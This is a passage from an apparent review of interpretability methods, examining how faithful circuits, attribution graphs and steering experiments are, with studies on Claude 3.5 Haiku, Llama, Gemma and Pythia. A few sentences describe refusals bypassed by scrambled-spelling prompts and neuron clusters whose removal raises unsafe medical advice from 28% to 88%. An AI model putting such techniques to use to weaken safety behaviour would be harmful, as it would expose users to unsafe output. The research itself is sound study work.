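A circuit with low specificity can still be correct, because a model may well use the same MLP layers for arithmetic and for science questions. A mismatch between the scores and the test may also contribute to the low specificity. The scores estimate the effect of switching to a corrupted prompt, while the test sets components to zero, which also destroys their general functions. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used averages instead of zeros, so the mismatch is probably not the whole explanation. Their results still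 count against using such a circuit to edit one ability of a model without harming others.

### Why different circuits pass the same test

Parallel pathways are the simplest reason that different circuits can be equally faithful. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the behavior, a circuit containing only one is as faithful as a circuit containing only the other, even if the two circuits share no internal edges.

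Cancellation has a similar effect. Suppose a circuit reaches a logit difference of 3.5, and the model also contains a head that adds 1 and another that subtracts 1. The score is the same whether the circuit includes both heads or neither. This may partly explain why the smaller circuit for the task with names did so well without the negative name movers. Errors can also cancel across prompts, since a circuit that overshoots on some and undershoots on others can match the model's average.

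Larger circuits can also be faithful. The whole network is always perfectly faithful, and adding edges that have no effect often leaves a good circuit's score unchanged. Minimality excludes circuits with such unnecessary edges, but it doesn't determine which of two pathways to keep when neither contains any. Completeness would require the circuit to include both pathways, but testing it fully would mean checking every set of components, which is infeasible.

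A faithful circuit is therefore evidence that its components are enough to produce the behaviour under a stated ablation. Calling it *the* mechanism requires evidence against the alternatives. Wang and colleagues took a step toward this by using their account of the circuit to predict a failure. The circuit picks out the name that appears only once, so they wrote passages that repeat both names. In one, John and Mary go to a store, an added sentence describes Mary's day, and then John hands over some milk. On these passages, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not explain the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

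## Steering experiments on attribution graphs

With an attribution graph, researchers can make the kind of prediction that Wang and colleagues made from their circuit, but for an individual prompt. The graph estimates how much each internal feature contributed to other features and to the output, so researchers can predict what should happen when they turn a feature down. In a steering experiment, they turn the feature down and compare the result with the graph.

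Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs at the AI company Anthropic. Their paper, *Circuit Tracing*, details the weaknesses of its steering experiments.

### How a graph is built

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues first trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, which are like the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained the transcoder to reproduce the real MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. They did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token.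 The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which 235 were active.

When the features replaced every MLP layer in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the model got wrong or found easy. To explain a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a corrected copy of the model. They add a constant, called an error term, equal to the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction. They also freeze the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The copy then gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features are useful, because a copy with useless features and large error terms would match just as well.

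Freezing these parts leaves only fixed weights between one feature and the next. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between the two features, and $h_t$ is the target's total input before its activation threshold. The weight is a derivative, so an edge is gradient times input. In the frozen copy, that product is exact for direct effects on a feature's input. (The same freezing links the method to LRP.) Word embeddings and error terms also have edges into features. Error terms have no incoming edges, since nothing in the graph explains them.

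A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes", and most of their steering experiments change a whole supernode at once.

The cross-layer design also simplifies the graph in a way that may not match the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contains a path through seven Copenhagen features, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph collapses all the Copenhagen features into the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph is wrong about the mechanism if the model contains this mutual reinforcement.

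### From a graph to a prediction

Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" has an edge of 3 into a feature for "6 plus 9", and the second feature's other inputs add up to 2, so its total input is 5. If a researcher multiplies the first feature's activation by −1, its contribution goes from 3 to −3 and the total falls to −1. With a threshold of zero, the second feature switches off, and any feature that depends on it should fall too. In general, multiplying a source's activation by $M$ changes the target's input by $(M-1)A_{s\to t}$.

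For longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I-P)^{-1} - I$$

If feature A supplies 0.5 of feature B's input, and B supplies 0.4 of feature C's, the path from A to C contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the score. The calculation ignores signs, so the score estimates how much a feature matters but not the direction of its effect.

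To test a graph, the researchers change a feature's activation, usually by multiplying it by −1. They calculate the resulting MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold them at those values, and let the real model compute everything after that range. They hold the attention patterns at their original values here too.

### 36 + 59

The best-known example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, some features respond to the last digit of each number and others to its rough size. These features feed separate pathways, one that computes the last digit of the sum and others that estimate its magnitude. The pathways combine late in the network to produce 95.

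The last-digit pathway needs an intermediate step. A feature's input is the sum of contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active for the first two, it must also be active for at least one of the others, so it cannot respond only to sums of 5. The model therefore has "lookup" features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, which then activate features for sums that end in 5.

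When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6", activity fell in the lookup features for 6 and 9 and in the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The features for a sum of about 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. When they instead reversed the features for the rough size of either number, activity fell in the magnitude pathway and the last-digit pathway was unaffected.

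The graph implies that the 5 should change and that the answer should stay in the nineties, and the results of both experiments, 98 and 91, match this. It does not predict which digit should replace the 5, so the 98 confirms nothing more precise than the 91 does. Adding 9 to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, and the model answered 91. The researchers advise skepticism about this sort of numerology.

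Reversing a transcoder feature may also insert false information, as other ablations can, because these features are never negative in normal operation. The 8 and the 1 might partly reflect how those layers respond to "minus 6" and "minus 9".

### Quantitative checks

Case studies can't show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also made broader checks on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured the change in the output. A feature's influence score predicted the size of that change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

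They then compared the influence between pairs of features with the measured change in the later feature when the earlier one was ablated. The average rank correlation was 0.72. This is good evidence that a graph is a useful guide to which features to test. But the correlation compares only the ranks of absolute values, so a graph could get every sign wrong, or overestimate every effect tenfold, and still have a correlation of 0.72.

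In a third check, the researchers made the same change to the frozen copy and the real model, then compared how it spread from layer to layer. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 0.4, so a difference in direction alone could account for most of the error at that layer.

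The copy's predictions diverged significantly more from the real model's behaviour over later layers, and they were much less accurate about the size of a change than about its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause, since the real model rescales its activations after a change and the copy does not. Accurate reconstruction is a poor substitute for testing interventions, because larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activations better but were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change and clearly worse at predicting its size.

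Many case studies succeeded despite this buildup of errors, probably in part because their tests were less demanding. They changed groups of features and checked whether other groups went up or down, while the graph implies a specific effect for every feature at every layer.

### Confirmations that are nearly forced

Some of the agreement between graphs and steering experiments follows from how the researchers set up the experiments. Consider a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of the output token:

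| Step | How the change gets there | Could the graph be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | The researcher adds the change to the residual stream, and B reads it through fixed weights | Hardly |
| B → C | The real model's MLP layers must respond to the change as the transcoder does | Yes |
| C → output | The remaining layers must pass the effect on without cancelling it | Yes |

With attention frozen, the fall in B follows almost entirely from how the edge is calculated. The edge is the product of A's activation and a weight, and the experiment changes A's activation and measures the result through the same weight. Ameisen and colleagues call such confirmations "nearly forced", and guaranteed if the altered layers end where B receives its input. The effects on C and on the output are the real test.

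In the addition example, A is "ends in 6", B is the lookup for 6 and 9, and C is "sum ends in 5". The fall in the lookup features is weak evidence. The fall in the later features and the new answer are stronger evidence because they could have turned out differently. The correlation of 0.72 pools all pairs of features, so it includes some easy cases like the fall in the lookup features.

Steering experiments can also test a prediction that an intervention will have little effect. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two parallel paths, one from the athlete and one from the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either path greatly affected the model's preference for "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on the features of the other path. If the graph had missed a connection between the paths, suppressing one could have changed the other more.

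For each group of features, the researchers also tried ending the intervention at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect on the output. The largest of several measurements is higher than a typical one, and noise or side effects can raise it further. Varying the layer is reasonable because an intervention that ends too early misses part of what a feature writes, and one that ends too late overwrites the effects under test. But a researcher could choose the layer using one set of prompts and keep it fixed for another.

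Steering strength raises a similar problem. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little to notice, so researchers usually push it below zero. To activate an inactive feature, they often set it well above its normal range. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group, reversing the feature for "say A as the second letter" hardly changed the output until the feature reached −5 times its original value. Ameisen and colleagues explain that this group had only one feature, while the equivalent group for D had six, and that single features capture only part of a mechanism. That may be right, but a strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart without knowing the effect of an equally strong push on unrelated features.

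### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph treats the attention patterns as fixed and doesn't explain them, though for some prompts they are the main thing to explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of the predicted one, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt".

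In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on the option labelled B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Like the graph, the usual steering experiments hold attention fixed, so a graph could pass all of them and still omit how the model chose its answer.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. A model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, and the graph would not show them. Error terms sometimes carry most of the signal, too. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

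### 36,000 small pushes

More recent work tests many more edges. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) build graphs for whole conversations. Their sparse autoencoders describe the average activation over one turn (a single message from the user or the assistant), so a graph needs one set of features per turn instead of one per token. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, this cuts the number of possible nodes from about 128,000 to about 5,000.

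The steering experiments tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations, for three types of autoencoder, for a total of 36,000 interventions on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Each intervention added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn, and the researchers measured the change in the target feature's input. The change had the same sign as the edge in almost 100% of interventions overall, and in at least 95% of them in every graph.

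This result is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. An edge here is an activation multiplied by an averaged derivative, and for a small enough change the derivative gives the right sign by definition. The strongest edges are also the least likely to change sign. As with the step from A to B in the chain, the test mostly confirms that the gradient was calculated correctly and remains accurate over a short distance.

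The sizes of the effects matched the edge weights less well. Der and colleagues report substantial correlations between the two, but these fell as conversations got longer. They attribute the fall to higher-order effects that a linear estimate misses. The set-up may also contribute, because an edge weight includes the source feature's activation and is divided by the length of the source turn, while every push has the same magnitude at every token. Two features with activations of 1 and 4 could have the same effect when pushed equally, but their edge weights would differ by a factor of four. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing a score with an intervention it was not designed to predict, as in Dhawan's fly model.

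In one comparison by Der and colleagues, the more plausible attribution graph was the less faithful one, at least for individual edges. They traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing requests to producing repetitive nonsense. The turn-averaged graph gave a coherent explanation involving features for safety disclaimers, nuclear weapons and attempts to override safety rules. A graph built from ordinary token-level features led instead to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which they regard as having no sensible connection to the nonsense. But in the intervention tests, the token-level edges agreed with the measured effects better than the turn-averaged edges did.

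### Steering clusters automatically

Grouping features by hand lets researchers choose groups that fit the explanation they prefer. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping, using a model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. It computes how much each neuron depends on each input token and how much it contributes to each likely output. An algorithm clusters neurons with similar profiles, and language models write and score a description of each cluster. *ADAG* then steers the clusters by setting their activations to zero or, in some experiments, doubling them.

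Llama 3.1 8B answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues removed each of the 25 clusters in the attribution graph for this question in turn. Removing the one labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other clusters made almost no difference, as expected for those with unrelated labels such as "Hawaii Hilo". In a question about California, removing the "capital city first token" cluster changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California".

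Steering worked less well on addition. The experiment grouped neurons into 256 clusters using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, then steered the 57 clusters in the graph for 18 + 24. Neither removing nor doubling any of them changed the top answer from 42. Some small effects fit the clusters' labels. Removing a cluster for even sums, for example, gave the odd numbers 41 and 43 probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%. Other effects did not fit, such as those of the cluster labelled "sums near 42": the probability of 42 was 89.1% when this cluster was doubled and 93.8% when it was removed.

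This result shows that a cluster can have a sensible label and a clear pattern of activity but no noticeable effect on its own. Parallel pathways may have compensated for each missing cluster. The result does not contradict those for 36 + 59, which come from a different model, different units and a stronger intervention.

The third experiment used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give unsafe medical advice. Without steering, 28% of the responses were unsafe. Removing a cluster labelled as a safety redirect raised the rate to 88%, and doubling the cluster lowered it to 20%. For a second cluster, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, removal lowered the rate to 12% and doubling raised it to 90%. Both clusters' attribution scores across variants of the prompt also correlated with the rate of unsafe answers in the expected direction.

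If a cluster's attribution rises with the unsafe rate, removing the cluster should lower the rate and doubling it should raise it. The reverse should hold if the correlation is negative. Only four of the 20 clusters fit this pattern under both interventions. Doubling a cluster labelled "safety refusal trigger" raised the unsafe rate to 66%. Thirty of the 40 interventions raised the rate, though some of these changes are within the sampling error of 50 responses. Almost any disturbance to the model might weaken its caution somewhat. Steering random groups of neurons of the same size would test this. The two main clusters had much larger effects than most others, so general disturbance probably doesn't fully explain them.

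### Features that match but never fire

All of these graphs also depend on the features matching their labels. Researchers often check a dictionary of features by testing whether one of them points in the same direction as a known concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether features matched this way have any causal effect, mostly in a toy model where the true concepts are known. The model compresses 32 concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well.

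A well-trained sparse autoencoder had matching features for all 22 concepts, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of these features never became active when their concept was present, although their similarity was above 0.999. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 18 concepts had a match, and three of the matching features never fired. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 77% for the degraded autoencoder, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 best matches, most of which had a similarity below 0.90.

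The two near-perfect failures have a clear explanation in the toy model. The model stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions, $d$ and $-d$, and the autoencoder learned one feature for each pair. Such a feature computes something like $\mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot h)$ from the activation $h$. It is active for the first concept, where $h = d$, and inactive for the second, where $h = -d$ and the ReLU outputs zero. But the usual matching rule ignores signs, so it counts the feature as a match for both concepts.

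Ablating the feature when only the second concept is present does nothing, since the feature is already at zero. Steering it to a negative value adds $-d$ to the activations and produces the second concept with little effect on others. In one case, Bal found that this raised the intended concept 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. A steering experiment can therefore succeed with a feature that never responds to the concept in normal use. This is also a reason to be careful with reversed features, because pushing one below zero might insert an opposite concept as well as remove the intended one.

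Evidence from a real language model is limited so far. For GPT-2 small, Bal wrote example prompts for 83 concepts and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching features never fired. The true directions are unknown in a real model, so this rate is weak evidence about transcoders like Anthropic's. A researcher can still easily check a feature by running prompts that contain the concept and seeing whether the feature fires.

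### What a stricter test would need

A stricter steering test would need controls with random features, predictions fixed in advance, and a comparison of the sizes of effects as well as their signs. It should also let attention change, since changing the model's activations changes its attention.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) comes closest to providing the needed controls. Birardi and Paulo automatically group a graph's features by how they respond to a few related prompts, then try to swap one answer for another in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For example, they suppress the features for one state, its capital and a city in it, amplify those for Texas, Austin and Dallas, and check whether the model now answers "Austin". They ran 44,596 such interventions without freezing attention.

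They compared the results with two controls. One used random features, equal in number and spread over the same layers. The other used the features with the highest influence scores, whatever their labels. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer:

| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
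| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The gap is large in the first two tasks and smaller in the last. Strong steering alone does not explain the results, nor does choosing influential features without regard to their meaning. When Austin was the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states, compared with 38 when hand-made groups supplied the Texas features.

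Birardi and Paulo chose some of the settings for each swap after seeing the results. They tried seven combinations of city, state and answer features and kept the best. If a swap failed at the default strength, 20 times a feature's original value, they searched for a strength that worked. They also searched over strengths for the controls, which makes the comparison much fairer, but a strength chosen to make a swap succeed cannot test whether the graph gives the right size of effect. Some of the swaps also amplify features that directly promote the target answer, which is close to writing the answer into the model. Swaps that change only the city or the state features are better tests of whether the model reasons in two steps.

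Researchers can fix their predictions in advance even in small studies. Der and colleagues wrote eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph of a 12-paragraph set of instructions, and expected each question to raise the attribution to its paragraph compared with a neutral question. It did in all eight cases, though only by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. They did not delete the paragraphs to see whether the answers changed.

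Addition would suit a full version of the test. When Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 from examples of text, they mistook it for a feature for sums ending in 5. Suppressing it during 36 + 59 could not reveal the mistake, because either kind of feature would help produce the 5. Comparing 46 + 29 with 47 + 28 could reveal it, because both sums equal 75 but only the first adds numbers ending in 6 and 9. A researcher could use other sums to choose the layer and strength of the suppression, record how far the logit of "75" should fall in each case, and then suppress the feature. If the feature is specific to 6 and 9, the logit should fall by about the predicted amount for 46 + 29 and hardly at all for 47 + 28. Suppressing random features from the same layers should produce no such difference.

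## What changed between the two periods: the tests, the formulas or the objects

Nobody in 2013 could have used a saliency map to make a prediction as specific as the one for 46 + 29. Yet the scores in attribution graphs and circuit research come from nearly the same formulas as the old heatmaps. Comparing the formulas shows how much of the mathematics is new and helps separate the possible reasons researchers now rely on these scores again.

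### The formulas side by side

Three of the main scores in circuit research have close counterparts from the earlier period:

| Older score | Newer score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input: $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ | Attribution patching: $(a'-a)\cdot\nabla M(a)$ | A difference between two prompts replaces the feature's value |
| Integrated gradients: $(x_i-x'_i)$ times the average gradient between baseline and input | EAP-IG: $(z'_u-z_u)$ times the average gradient between the two prompts | The difference belongs to an internal component, but the path still runs through the input |
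| LRP: $a_i\,\rho_i$ | Relevance patching: $(a'_i-a_i)\,\rho_i$ | A difference between two prompts replaces the activation |

Here $\rho_i$ is the coefficient that LRP's backward rules give to component $i$, and $u$ is the component at the start of an edge. All six scores multiply a change by a slope. Attribution patching and relevance patching (RelP) each keep the slope of the older method and differ from it only in the change they use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also uses RelP without a second prompt, which reduces the score to LRP's original formula.

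EAP-IG departs further from integrated gradients because it loses completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in output. Suppose the blend between the two prompts goes from 0 to 1, a component's activation is the square of the blend, and the output is the square of the activation. The activation and the output both change by 1. The gradient with respect to the activation averages 2/3 over the blend, so the score is 2/3. Moving the activation itself in even steps would give the correct score of 1. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave completeness as a main reason to use integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues adopted a version without it because the resulting circuits performed better when run.

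LRP has also spread to tools that do not score components. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The method relies on averaged derivatives, computed in a backward pass that uses LRP's rules.

### Two traditions that freeze the same things

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues block the gradient through the attention patterns and the normalisation factors. Two of the LRP rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list for transformers do the same thing. The LN-rule treats the factor that a normalisation layer divides by as a constant, and the AH-rule treats the attention weights as constants. The methods differ at the MLP layers, where an attribution graph goes through transcoder features and RelP goes through the model's own neurons.

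LRP's developers and Ameisen and colleagues froze attention for different reasons. LRP's developers wanted to conserve relevance, which can be lost when an input affects both what a head copies and how strongly it attends. Ameisen and colleagues wanted direct effects between features to be linear, and to study what a model does with its attention separately from why it attends where it does. Their different derivations led to the same calculation, as had happened with LRP's basic rule and gradient times input.

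With attention frozen, both methods therefore give a score of zero to any component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends. Some heads in the circuit for the task with names work this way, steering the name movers away from the repeated name. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not apply the AH-rule when they compared RelP with activation patching on that task, but "Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis" does freeze attention.

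Another LRP rule, the half-rule, handles the gated MLP layers of newer models, which multiply two signals computed from the same input. Suppose an earlier component with activation $x$ supplies $2x$ to one side and $3x$ to the other, so the output is $6x^2$. At $x=1$, removing the component lowers the output by 6, but gradient times input gives 12 because it counts the product twice. The half-rule halves the gradient at the multiplication and gives 6. The rule is wrong when only one signal changes. Setting the $2x$ signal to zero also lowers the output by 6, but the half-rule predicts 3. It splits the credit between the two signals, as integrated gradients did for the butterfly and the leaf, so even this small correction suits one kind of intervention better than another.

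### Changing one thing at a time

Better tests, better formulas and easier objects could each explain the return of attribution. All three changed between 2013 and 2026, so we cannot separate their effects by comparing the two periods, but some experiments changed only one of them.

"Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis" keeps the test fixed and changes the formula from integrated gradients to RelP. Llama 3.1 8B has to complete sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with the subject. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers scored the model's components on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their averages, and measured the model's preference for the right verb on 40 other pairs. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. Keeping about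 200 neurons chosen by RelP preserved nearly all of the preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. RelP was also the best attribution method on the MIB benchmark.

The choice of formula therefore matters, although RelP's advantage varies. RelP did not improve the circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream, and in an earlier comparison on a much smaller model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found it only about as faithful as integrated gradients. RelP is also not very new, since it is the LRP of 2015 with rules added for the parts of a transformer that did not exist then.

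The return of attribution methods did not depend on transcoders, which are new. Researchers were using attribution patching to choose circuits in 2023, two years before Anthropic's attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues say that one could build the graphs from MLP neurons and still learn something useful.

The choice of object to score can matter as much as the scoring method. The best comparison comes from a single model, GPT-2 small. On the same task and with the same formula, the gradient agreed closely with activation patching for attention outputs but poorly for MLP outputs.

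Pixels are a particularly awkward choice because they have no natural replacement value, and few photographs have a counterpart that differs in only one respect. When two sentences differ in one word, running the network on the second sentence gives each component a replacement value that comes from an ordinary input. A researcher can use that value to calculate the score and then insert it into the network to check the score.

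A contrasting sentence may matter less as a baseline than it seems. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, an October 2026 study of verb agreement, compares RelP scores that use a contrasting sentence as the baseline with scores that use zero. The two versions ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of their top 1,024.

The training sentences could explain the match. Half have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so averaging over them brings the contrast between singular and plural into the zero-baseline score. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after a plural subject and 1 after a singular one, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the preference for the plural verb. Each unit then helps the right verb by 0.5 in the plural sentence and hurts it by 0.5 in the singular one. Measured from zero, the neuron's scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which average 0.5.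 Measured from the other sentence, they are both 1, so the average is twice as large. The average doubles in this way for every neuron whose effect per unit on the plural preference is the same in both sentences, so the ranking of these neurons does not change.

An attribution can score badly on an easier object and well on a harder one. Circuits made of internal components often failed the stricter tests, while most of the heatmaps that Kuturin and colleagues tested on edited photographs beat random noise.

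Better tests do not directly make scores more accurate. A gradient predicts the effect of a patch equally well whether or not anyone runs the patch. A score's accuracy depends on the formula and the object, while testing gives researchers grounds for believing or doubting the score. Tests can improve scores indirectly by revealing errors that researchers then fix. Kramár and colleagues, for example, worked out their correction for saturated attention after looking for components that gradients had missed. A test also has to make the change whose effect the score predicts, as Dhawan's mismatched scores for the fly model showed.

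### Older tests and cheap scores

Researchers were already testing attributions by intervention before 2018. They were running deletion tests by 2015, and in 2016 Selvaraju and colleagues checked their heatmaps by covering one patch of the image at a time, which is close to activation patching.

The two periods differ in what the score was supposed to estimate. Attribution patching was introduced as an approximation to activation patching, which researchers already used. When the two disagree about a component's effect, the approximation is wrong, even if activation patching is itself a poor guide to mechanism. Saliency maps had no agreed measurement to be checked against. When a map did badly in a deletion test, its defenders could reasonably blame the damaged images, and Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as a reason to rely on axioms.

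Speed is a more serious complication for the view that better standards brought attribution back. Nanda gave speed as the main reason to care about attribution patching and supported the method with experiments on GPT-2 small, but said that much more data would have been ideal. Nanda also argued that the method fails mostly where activation patching also fails. Kramár and colleagues later found a clear exception in saturated attention, where the gradient approximation fails but activation patching still works.

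Researchers also seem to have adopted attribution patching before they had much evidence of its accuracy. Syed and colleagues used it to choose circuits in 2023, Kramár and colleagues published their study of missed components in 2024, and Zhang and Wang measured the errors in effect sizes in 2026. For about the first year, researchers had a clear definition of error for these scores but only a rough idea of how large the errors were.

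Speed cannot be the whole explanation either, since gradients were just as fast to compute in 2013. Their speed became valuable when researchers wanted to run millions of patches and lacked the compute to do so. Speed is a good reason to use an approximation when an exact measurement exists, but it is not evidence that the approximation is accurate.

### From explanation to hypothesis

Nanda calls attribution patching an "exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique, not a confirmatory technique". Its scores only identify candidate components to test in an experiment, whereas a 2013 heatmap was the finished explanation. The study of verb agreement is a good example of this split between scoring and testing, and it also shows where the split fails.

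In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models learn to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They followed one model with a billion parameters and ten training runs of a smaller one. They scored every MLP neuron with RelP, which they describe as a hypothesis generator, and then tested the top-ranked neurons by intervention.

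They used two measures. Let $G$ be the model's preference for the original sentence's verb, as a difference in log-probability. It is $G^b$ on the original sentence and $G^s$ on the sentence with the other subject. For a set of components $C$,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

where $C\leftarrow\text{avg}$ means replacing the components' activations with their averages, and $C\leftarrow s$ means replacing them with their values from the other sentence. For the final circuit in the larger model, $G^b$ was 3.48 and $G^s$ was −3.48. Averaging the circuit's activations left a preference of 0.76, so the necessity was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Swapping them moved the preference to −2.29, so the sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96 = 83%.

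This circuit has only 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons carry the subject's grammatical number at the subject, and the head moves this information to the end of the sentence, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. RelP found only part of this circuit. Yao and colleagues located the head by intervening on each head in turn, which is feasible in a model with 128 heads. They added a few neurons by hand after a separate search for directions that encode number, then dropped three of the 21 candidates because removing them made little difference.

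The circuit also worked on sentences that were not used to select it. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia articles, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. It failed on sentences with an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", so it is not a general mechanism for agreement.

### What the score still has to prove

An attribution score needs less evidence behind it when it is used to generate hypotheses, but how much less depends on the conclusion. Yao and colleagues did not need RelP to be accurate in order to show that these 18 neurons matter. They could have chosen the candidates at random, as long as the interventions on new sentences confirmed them.

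The claim that few other neurons matter is harder to support, since a poor attribution score could have hidden some. Yao and colleagues addressed this by intervening on the whole pathway, which includes the same head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the layers and positions they considered. The necessity was 83% and the sufficiency 88%, only five points higher than for the 18 neurons and the head. That comparison does not rely on RelP, so the claim that the circuit is a small part of the pathway is well supported. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They left out the first MLP layer because ablating it damages the model's predictions in general.

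Their main finding about training depends much more on the score. They counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject they needed for at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. In the larger model the number fell from 555 at training step 2,000 to 31 at the end, while accuracy on agreement was above 90% at both points. They conclude that the circuit became sparser, but the count would also fall if RelP ranked neurons better in the finished model than in the early one. A variant of RelP gave the same pattern at both points, which is somewhat reassuring, though the two variants share most of their approximations. All 18 neurons of the final circuit were in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients, but that comparison covers only the finished model.

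Measuring each neuron's effect directly could show whether the quality of the ranking changes between an early and a late checkpoint. One RelP pass over all the MLP neurons at one word took about 40 seconds on a single GPU, and one measurement of necessity or sufficiency took one or two seconds. The model has 131,072 MLP neurons at each word, so measuring every neuron's necessity at the subject would take at least 36 hours. That is too slow to repeat for every checkpoint and training run, but it is feasible for two checkpoints. Measuring neurons one at a time would not detect those that matter only in combination.

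In one place, Yao and colleagues also used low scores as evidence of absence. They ignored the neurons at both occurrences of "the", partly because RelP gave them very low scores. Nanda's emphasis on false negatives is a reason to be wary of this. But here an intervention supports the decision, since the heads that carry number read almost nothing from those words.

### Which units to score

An attribution score also depends on how researchers divide up the network. They turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. "Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis" finds that circuits of raw neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features.

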